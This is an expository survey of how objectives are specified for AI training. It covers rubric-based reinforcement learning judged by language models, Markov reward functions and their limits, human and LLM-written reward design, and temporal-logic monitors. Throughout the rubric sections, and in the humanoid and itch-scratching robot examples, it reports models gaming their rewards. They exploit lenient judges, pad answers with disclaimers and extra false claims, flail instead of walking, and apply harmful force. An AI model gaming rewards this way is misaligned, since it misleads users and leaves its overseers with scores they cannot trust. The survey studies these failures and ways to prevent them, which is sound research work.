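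By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the newly credited criteria were ones the panel thought the answers didn't meet. Models with two and four times as many parameters showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points on medical questions. HealthBench scores confirmed that quality suffered. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. (The paper says the weak-judge run lost 25% of its gain, but these figures give 19%.)

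Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of the wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36%, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, for example by naming a heart attack but leaving out the ambulance. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related claim or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single ones might therefore help with any judge.

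A developer without a panel may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unaided. When the weak judge was used for training, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end.

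The panel is an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' verdicts with experts' on about 3,200 criteria in each subject, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Panel members scored 79 to 81, about the same as human graders' agreement with each other. But the strong training judge scored 80, so some of the 15–28% exploitation in its runs may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge scored 76 and 75. The rise in its exploitation rate is better evidence than the level, because a constant error rate in the panel wouldn't produce a rise.

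In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the judge. They can then observe, without needing a perfect standard, when a model starts to exploit a particular bias.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the base model, the same model before this training, on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Without the rubric, panel members also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

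| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The proposed cause is that rubrics mostly reward including things. A language model sorted all 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions. Criteria met by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but it is much harder to list every way an answer could be misleading, padded or slightly false. The medical overseer's rubric has the same bias, with 25 points for things to do and 5 for a thing to avoid.

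The trained model changed as this predicts. It met 42.5% of the first kind of criterion, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same question, those that met more criteria about including things tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false hardly changed, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

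This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties to see whether the problem shrank. They trained only one model for each combination of subject and judge, and used models for all the judging. The comparison with human experts covered verdicts on single criteria, not preferences between whole answers. Judges working without a rubric were also told to mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong, which may have widened the gap. Some reversal seems likely to be real, given how much longer the answers became, but a group of doctors would probably have produced a figure other than 78.4%.

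Judging the same models on HealthBench gave a milder result. Its criteria are better balanced than RubricHub's, with 76.1% of the weight on including things and 22.5% on avoiding them. On 33% of the questions where both methods produced a clear winner, judging with the rubric favoured the trained model and judging without it favoured the base model, compared with 70% for RubricHub. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation, though the two sets also differ in their questions and who wrote the criteria.

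### Adding up the points

Adding up the points is another possible cause. Suppose answer C recommends an antacid and lists foods to avoid in under 60 words, but never mentions the heart. It gets 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 points, for a reward of 0.36. Answer B tells the person to call an ambulance but gets only 0.32. Raising the ambulance criterion from 6 points to 8 would put B ahead, but the overseer would have to anticipate every such combination. When points are added up, enough easy criteria can always make up for a missed critical one.

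*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by keeping the wording of the criteria fixed and changing only how the verdicts combine into a reward. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions and measured two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the ordinary score on each question's criteria. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that doctors agreed on, about whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular person. One of these criteria is that advice to seek help shouldn't be buried in a long text.

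| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the sum cut appropriateness by more than half while coverage rose. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone didn't cause the drop in appropriateness.

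Grouping the same criteria, and giving an answer a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, ProRubric, recovered slightly more. It also has a language model rewrite each group as a single description, and it adds a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

The researchers could see the problem before training by editing the model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Under the sum, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Even a harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about a point. Grouping removed the benefit of naming an item. Failure clauses penalized recommending an unnecessary high-risk test, which the sum had not penalized.

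The researchers changed the cause directly and repeated each run three times, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But it doesn't replace Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Every version in the table that used a rubric as a reward still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Answers under ProRubric were still about three times as long as the untrained model's, because the groups' points add up and extra material still earns points. A failure clause also adds a penalty, which Mahmoud and colleagues had found missing.

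The effect depends on the subject. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. In writing, training on the ordinary sum improved the answers, and judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time.

Grouping also prevents the medical overseer from giving partial credit within a group. If the first two criteria formed one group worth 16 points, answer B would lose its 6 points for mentioning the ambulance, and a late warning would earn no more than no warning. Scoring the whole rubric at once avoids this. It did as well as ProRubric in medicine and was the best method in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. But the overseer no longer controls how much each criterion counts, which was one of the main reasons for writing a rubric with points.

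### Making rubrics harder to exploit

A model can also learn shortcuts because the same criteria recur across rubrics. If "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, the model can earn those points every time by opening its answer with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so a shortcut earns points only some of the time. Within a step, all answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable.

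They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score answers to questions from other datasets. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score in training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
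| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. With smaller models, the average gain ranged from nothing to 5.3 points, and the better dropout rate varied by subject. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate good answers from bad, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning to exploit those same criteria.

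Stopping training when the score peaks would help more than dropout. In both subjects, the best score without dropout is higher than the later average with it. But a developer has to know when the peak comes, and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much per word as the training judge. Dropout adds no calls to the judge, so it is a cheap safeguard for developers who might train too long.

A program can check some criteria without a judge's opinion. It can count the words in the medical assistant's answer, or check that a source follows each dose, though not that the source supports the dose. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used programs to check answers to questions about images, such as counting objects or reading a chart. For each checkable criterion, a language model copies the relevant value out of the answer and a program compares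 it with the correct value. The language model is given neither the correct value nor the image, because with either one it might fill in a value that the answer never stated. A judge model handles the remaining criteria, which made up about 39% of the criteria in the judge's training data.

To test this part of the method, Yu and colleagues built 1,000 faulty answers and counted how often they received credit they didn't deserve.

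| Kind of faulty answer | Judge alone | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without a final answer | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Wrong but plausible | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Written to fool the judge | 21.2% | 18.0% |

Accuracy on normal answers stayed at about 95%. The reductions are modest, but training can reinforce any remaining mistake many times over. The whole method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to as much as 78.2, compared with 77.4 for training on final answers alone with the same data. That gain can't be attributed to the program checks, because the method also gives no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion.

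Program checks had mixed results in the checklist experiments. On FollowBench, they raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 73.8 to 75.3, but they lowered the score of a version of the model without earlier instruction training from 55.3 to 51.7. A program can also be too literal. On a checklist for a translation into Spanish, the program gave full marks to a string of gibberish that the judge scored at zero.

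### Adding the missing criteria

None of these methods finds a criterion that nobody thought of. In 2025, Rezaei and colleagues tried to find such criteria by comparing answers during training. For each question, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each pairing one from the current model with one from an earlier version, and writes weighted criteria based on the differences. After duplicates are removed, about eight new criteria are added to the original rubric before the next update. For example, if the model has started to praise its own advice as "the most relevant", the comparison can reveal this so that the rubric can penalise it.

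They also proved that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so finding an important missing criterion lowers this limit more than finding a trivial one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the language model will find the important criteria or weight them correctly.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human-written rubrics, with and without the new criteria. The first two rows of the table come from training on everyday questions and the last two from training on scientific ones.

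| Test | Human-written rubrics | With new criteria added |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| Unseen scientific questions, marked by human-written rubrics | 39.2 | 41.5 |

Adding one fixed set of general requirements to every rubric helped less on all four tests. The 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 points after correcting for answer length, so longer answers may account for much of it. The experiments also didn't measure how often the judge wrongly marked criteria as met, so they don't directly show that hacking decreased.

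Other researchers improve the rubric before training begins. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares candidate rubrics for a question by how they rank artificial pairs of answers, and discourages unnecessary criteria. It relies on a language model that may misjudge answers it can't check, such as complex code. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics, and describes this as complementary to methods like dropout that work during training.

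Automatic additions make validation harder. The medical overseer could read six criteria and confirm that they match the four wishes. But a language model writes and weights about eight new criteria for every question at every training step, too many for anyone to read. A new criterion might reward answers that explain the causes of heartburn in detail, which would improve completeness but work against the overseer's first wish. The overseer could reduce this risk by approving general rules for new criteria or by checking a sample, but Rezaei and colleagues didn't test whether people would agree with the added criteria.

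## Numerical reward functions

A reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes, rather than scoring a finished answer as a rubric does. A learning program then looks for the behaviour with the highest total. The overseer can state only what each situation is worth, so everything else they want has to result from maximising that total.

### From numbers to behaviour

A *Markov reward function* assigns a number to each state and action, without regard to what happened earlier. The agent tries to maximise its *cumulative reward*, or return:

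G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the average return. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats reward as a kind of syntax, and two sets of numbers can mean the same thing if they put behaviours in the same order. For example, doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged.

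The sample reward function for the medical assistant subtracted 1,000 for a missed emergency and 0.01 for each word. An assistant that optimised it would give an empty answer to a question about hay fever, because that incurs no penalty. The overseer's four wishes don't include being helpful, because anyone reading them would take that for granted. A fuller reward function might add a term for helpfulness.

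| Event | Reward | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | +2 | What makes one answer better than another |
| Writes a word | −0.01 | That extra words may matter more in a long answer |
| Gives other advice before the warning | −20 | Nothing, if the state includes the text so far |
| States a dose without a source | −50 | That this is never acceptable |
| Misses an emergency | −1000 | That the overseer had no exact rate in mind |

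With these numbers, an answer of more than 200 words to a harmless question scores lower than no answer, and the overseer may not have noticed this.

The last row makes one missed emergency as bad as 100,000 extra words. It also sets how likely an emergency must be before the assistant should mention it. A 50-word warning lowers the reward by 0.5, so it is worth writing if the chance of an emergency is above 0.5/1000, or 1 in 2,000. The overseer could also reasonably have translated "far worse" as −100,000. The threshold would then be 1 in 200,000, and far more answers about heartburn would open with advice to call an ambulance.

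### A wish that no Markov reward can express

Suppose the overseer wants a two-paragraph answer to contain the heart attack warning exactly once, in either paragraph. The state records only which paragraph the assistant is writing, and in each paragraph the assistant either warns or doesn't. Warning earns a reward of a in the first paragraph and b in the second, while not warning earns c in the first and d in the second.

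| First paragraph | Second paragraph | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Warns | Doesn't warn | a + d |
| Doesn't warn | Warns | c + b |
| Warns | Warns | a + b |
| Doesn't warn | Doesn't warn | c + d |

The overseer needs each of the first two totals to be higher than each of the last two. The first two would then add up to more than the last two. But both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of numbers will work. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies b and d by the same factor wherever they appear.

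*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses this case, in the general form "choose differently in the two states", to show that some tasks have no Markov reward. It considers three ways an overseer might define a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions). Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Another of the paper's examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

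Whether a reward can express a task depends on what counts as expressing it. If the overseer instead wants the warning at least once, three of the four rows are acceptable. No reward can make those three equally good and the fourth worse, because if their totals are equal, the fourth total must be the same. A reward of 1 for each warning scores all three acceptable answers above the unacceptable one, but it scores the answer that warns twice highest, so training would produce assistants that repeat themselves.

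Both problems disappear if the state in the second paragraph also records whether the first contained a warning. The overseer can then reward a second-paragraph warning in one case and penalise it in the other. A *reward machine* adds this kind of memory. It is a small diagram of stages the agent moves through, each with its own rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a reward machine keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so standard training methods still work.

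A chatbot has this memory because its state is the whole conversation so far. The two-paragraph proof is not an obstacle for the medical assistant as developers normally build it, but it is more of a problem for robots and other agents with a compact state. They could be given a full record of their past, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that general rewards of this kind are a reasonable target for learning.

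### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also devised an algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's average return is a weighted sum of the rewards:

average return = sum over all states and actions of (expected discounted visits × reward)

The environment and the policy determine the expected visits, so only the rewards are unknown. Each requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality in those unknowns. Linear programming then finds the rewards that satisfy the inequalities by the widest margin. If the widest margin is zero, the task has no Markov reward.

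When the overseer has listed acceptable policies, the algorithm only has to ensure that they beat the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This keeps the running time manageable as the problem grows, but it depends on letting rewards take any value. If each reward must be 0 or 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so computer scientists expect every method to be slow in the worst cases.

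The researchers ran the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in small environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived examples, though a random set of policies is probably stranger than anything a person would ask for. The algorithm is of little use to the medical overseer, who can't list a chatbot's acceptable policies.

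Another theorem, more important in practice, is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. An overseer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward.

### Thresholds, gambles and what could have happened

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a cumulative reward can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about what the hypothesis means, it holds exactly when a person's preferences meet five conditions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines which familiar kinds of task the hypothesis does not cover.

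Skalse and Abate point out that whether a reward function can express a task depends on how much the overseer wants to specify. If the task is a single fixed policy that always does the same thing in the same state, some reward function will make that policy the best. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. Skalse and Abate therefore require a reward to put all policies in the right order. Their results would be less worrying to someone who could count on perfect optimisation.

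Skalse and Abate's first class of tasks has several objectives. Suppose the medical overseer wants the assistant to catch at least 99% of emergencies and, once it does, to be as brief as possible. Below 99%, no amount of brevity makes up for a lower catch rate, but once the assistant reaches 99%, only brevity counts. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can reproduce such a rule only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives with fixed weights, and no fixed weights work both below and above 99%.

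The second class involves attitudes to risk. Suppose one policy reliably earns 5, and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. A standard agent prefers the second because its average is higher, at 5.5. A cautious overseer might try to rescale the rewards so that a total of 11 counts for less than twice as much as a total of 5. Skalse and Abate proved that this fails if γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. If two reward functions put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the totals under one are the totals under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so the agent takes the same gambles under both.

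Tasks in the third class, called *modal*, depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. An example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In any one environment, the overseer can express this by penalizing every state with no way back. But finding those states requires a detailed map of the environment, and the same penalties will be wrong in a different environment. People give such instructions when they want an agent to avoid irreversible side effects.

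Adding memory to the state solves only some of these problems. If the state records the running total, the overseer can express risk aversion by setting each step's reward to the change in a rescaled total. Skalse and Abate mention a similar exception for tree-shaped environments, and a conversation is one because each text can be reached in only one way. Memory doesn't help with the 99% rule, which concerns an average over many conversations. It also doesn't help with the modal instruction, because a record of the past doesn't show which states can still be reached.

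Researchers have built specialised training methods for some tasks in each of the three classes, so these are limits on what rewards can express, not on what machines can learn. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives, including temporal logic, by what each can express.

As with rubric points, a reward that is a single number can't make the ban on unsourced doses absolute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that scalar rewards can't represent goals that a person considers impossible to measure on the same scale. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies agents with two rewards, where the second matters only if the first is tied. The best policies for these agents keep many of the convenient properties of the best policies under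 a single reward. The medical overseer could use the first reward for doses and the second for everything else. But the assistant would then accept any loss of helpfulness to make an unsourced dose even slightly less likely, and would probably stop mentioning doses at all.

### How experts choose the numbers

The theorems concern what a perfect designer could express with a reward function. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, write a reward function for a task where a suitable one certainly exists. They had already surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

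The task was a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants had to fill in only four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise is correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it.

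Almost all the participants (97%) added rewards or penalties to guide the agent, such as a bonus for not being thirsty. They knew that their reward had to work for any placement of the food and water, but more than half (53%) ended up with one whose best policy wasn't the intended one for at least one placement. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

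The main cause was that people scored each situation separately. Eighty-three percent reasoned roughly like one participant, who decided that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, then filled in the values in between.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under these values is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each value looks sensible on its own. Drinking forever earns about 0.3 per step with no risk. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives, and every step it then spends hungry and thirsty subtracts 1 from its total reward.

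Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. That person still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. The medical overseer could easily make the same mistake by awarding a point for every sentence that mentions emergency help. Each such sentence seems good, but the assistant would have no reason to stop writing them.

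Booth and colleagues also found that people *overfitted* their rewards, adjusting the numbers to suit one learning algorithm or its settings. They report this for 68% of participants, but that percentage counts only the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easier layouts, 15 of whom overfitted. The study retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms, and counted a person as overfitting if an earlier reward did much better than the final one under at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 in this test and submitted one that scored 1,031.

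The 68% figure may be too high, because with three algorithms and about four rewards per person, an earlier reward had several chances to do better. But tests without people support the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them, then ranked them again after changing only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Numbers that people have tuned by watching an agent therefore reflect the agent as well as what the people want.

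### One reward for each environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, proposed letting the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. They treat each of these as evidence about a single true reward that the designer can't write down. The chance that a designer with true reward θ writes a particular reward in a particular environment is proportional to

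exp(β × value, according to θ, of the behaviour that the written reward produces there)

This is Jeon and colleagues' model of roughly sensible choice, with the written reward as the chosen option. Multiplying the chances for all the environments and applying Bayes' rule gives a probability for every possible true reward. The robot then plans with the average of these rewards, weighted by probability.

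In two user studies, one with a grid and one with a robot arm, people designed a separate reward for each environment and also a single reward for all of them. Designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced *regret*, how far a robot's behaviour falls short of the best possible, by 69.8% in new environments. When the researchers varied the conditions, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. Separate design helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise the two methods did about equally well.

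The method would suit the medical overseer, who could set numbers for chest pain without thinking about hay fever. But in the grid study, participants saw the correct path and only had to find numbers that produced it. The study therefore measures how well people translate a known wish into numbers, which is easier than discovering what they want. The method also assumes that one true reward fits every environment, which Abel and colleagues proved can be false.

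### Checking a reward against a ranking

People can also test a reward function before training anything. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask someone who knows the task to rank a few examples of behaviour, and then check whether the reward ranks them the same way. If there are no ties, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

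The coefficient is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they disagree completely. In the paper's example, a self-driving car gets a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving policy that crashes one time in ten has an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, though most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The rewards for the three outcomes are in the right order, so the mistake shows up only when the designer also ranks a gamble between them.

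Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time from the numbers alone, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart of the rankings as well. The conditions were favourable because the researchers generated the expert's ranking from the true goal of the game, so it contained no mistakes.

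A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing eight weights from scratch for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. With six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Both groups could see which clips their weights favoured, so they differed only in whether they also saw a summary score. Tuning remained slow, at an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without.

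The coefficient checks numerical rewards against a ranking, so the medical overseer could test the penalty for a missed emergency by ranking assistants on their overall behavior.

### Reward functions written by language models

Developers increasingly have a language model write the reward function as a short program. The model reads a description of the task and usually some of the code for the simulated environment, then proposes several rewards. The system trains an agent on each, reports the results to the model and asks for improvements. In one round of a method called Eureka, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm, and the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

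*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced a benchmark called BIRD that compares such methods under the same conditions. The researchers tested 30 design choices, some from earlier methods and some of their own, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the version of the agent that scored highest on it during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
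- ranking rewards by how often the agent succeeded at the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work

More elaborate ideas, such as keeping a large population of rewards or generating fewer of them in later rounds, had small or unclear effects. Two new methods that combined simple choices ranked first and second across 21 tasks.

Revising the models' rewards improved the agents but rarely made the rewards more like those people had written. Over five rounds, with four methods and ten robot-arm tasks, the models' rewards moved significantly closer to the benchmark's own in only 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task, and further away in 10. Rewards with very different values can evidently produce similar behaviour, so an overseer can't validate a reward just by comparing it with a trusted one.

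The researchers also checked whether high scores meant good behaviour. Two of them watched clips of trained agents without knowing which method had produced each one, and rated how fully the agent completed the task and how natural it looked. For a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward. The agents flailed frantically, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural.

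Such behaviour can score well because the benchmark's reward for walking depends on an upright posture, a forward speed close to one metre per second and low effort, but not on taking steps. To rule out the possibility that the odd solutions were just accidents of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both scored about as well as the trained agents. People wrote this reward, so the flaw doesn't come from using a language model.

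The scripted policies are stronger evidence than the ratings. Only two people gave ratings, both knew the purpose of the study, and 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid were the lowest possible. The ratings do show that the reward function didn't distinguish walking from flailing, but not that a higher reward made the movement worse, because low-scoring agents looked unnatural too.

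In another task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video. The raters' judgments of whether an agent had completed its task agreed closely with the benchmark on simple robot-arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but only weakly on tasks that involved helping a patient (0.36). Some of the methods use a model to choose which reward to keep based on video frames. The researchers recommend also giving these models the relevant measurements, which requires someone to work out beforehand which measurements are relevant.

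## Temporal logic and structured requirement sentences

A reward function scores a robot's steps one at a time, so a robot can press painfully hard on a patient's arm for a moment and still finish with a high total. The overseer could instead state a rule about the whole task, for example that the force always stays below a limit. Temporal logic is designed to express such rules as formulas, each of which is either true or false of a complete record of behaviour. Amir Pnueli proposed the standard version, linear temporal logic (LTL), in 1977 for checking computer programs.

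### Always, eventually and until

The record of behaviour is a *trace*, a sequence of steps, each listing the basic statements that are true at that moment. For the medical assistant, each step could be one sentence of the conversation, and the basic statements could be "sign" (the user mentions a sign of an emergency), "warning", "advice" (any other advice), "dose" and "source". Answer B to the heartburn question, the long answer from the rubric example, then has the following trace.

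| Step | Sentence | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks about heartburn and mentions arm pain | sign |
| 2 | The assistant recommends an antacid | advice |
| 3 | It gives a dose | advice, dose |
| 4 | It lists foods to avoid | advice |
| 5 | It warns of a possible heart attack | warning |

Four operators connect the steps.

| Operator | Meaning | From step 1 of this trace |
|---|---|---|
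| Always (G) | True now and at every later step | "Always advice" is false |
| Eventually (F) | True now or at some later step | "Eventually warning" is true |
| Next (X) | True at the next step | "Next advice" is true |
| Until (U) | The second statement becomes true at some point, and the first is true at every step before that | "No advice until warning" is false |

The overseer's wishes about emergencies and doses become two short formulas, in which the arrow means "if … then":

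always (sign → (no advice until warning))

always (dose → source)

Answer A, which warns first and then recommends an antacid, satisfies both formulas, while Answer B breaks both. The second formula is the first version of the dose wish, in any format, to make it an absolute prohibition, because nothing else in the answer can make up for breaking it.

Writing the formulas settles questions that the English left open. An empty answer arguably satisfies the overseer's English rule that no other advice comes before the warning, but it breaks the formula, because "until" requires the warning to appear. It would pass under a variant called *weak until*, which drops this requirement. The borderline answer "Try an antacid, but this could be a heart attack" satisfies the formula, because the ban on advice covers only the steps before the one containing the warning. An overseer who wants to rule out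 that answer has to write "until (warning and no advice)".

Temporal logic can also state exact deadlines. The formula "next warning, or next next warning" requires the assistant to give a warning within its next two sentences. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds clock times and measured quantities, so an overseer can require a robot's force to stay below 5 newtons from the first second to the tenth.

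### What a formula can't carry

An overseer who wants short answers has to state a numerical limit, such as "always at most 60 words". The overseer never had this number in mind, and a 61-word answer fails as completely as a 600-word one.

The fourth wish is lost. If the overseer joins the two formulas with "and", a missed emergency and an unsourced dose both make the result false, and the logic cannot mark one as worse than the other. Researchers who study robots that work with people have the same difficulty. In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020) contrast a robot that stands too close to someone with one that drops an object it is helping a person carry, and they call for specifications that can rank such failures.

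Rates are also awkward to express in temporal logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a limit on false alarms over a moving window of time. Plain temporal logic can't add up numbers, so this rule needs a finite encoding or a richer language. The previous section's rule that the assistant should catch 99% of emergencies is the same kind of rule.

Any guarantee covers only what the overseer wrote. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that "no collisions" is an obvious rule for a self-driving car, but the safest way to join a busy motorway is to wait until no other car is near, which may mean never joining it.

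### From a formula to a monitor

A program can translate a formula into an *automaton*, a machine that reads a trace step by step and moves between a fixed number of states. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) notes that every formula about finite traces has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. If only the user's messages contain signs and only the assistant's contain advice, the emergency clause needs three states.

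| Current state | Next sentence | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Contains a sign | Waiting |
| Clear | Contains no sign | Clear |
| Waiting | Contains a warning | Clear |
| Waiting | Contains advice but no warning | Broken |
| Waiting | Contains neither | Waiting |
| Broken | Anything | Broken |

The machine starts in Clear, and a conversation satisfies the formula if the machine is also in Clear at the end. Answer A takes the machine to Waiting and back to Clear. Answer B breaks the rule at its first sentence, so a monitor could stop it before the user reads any of it.

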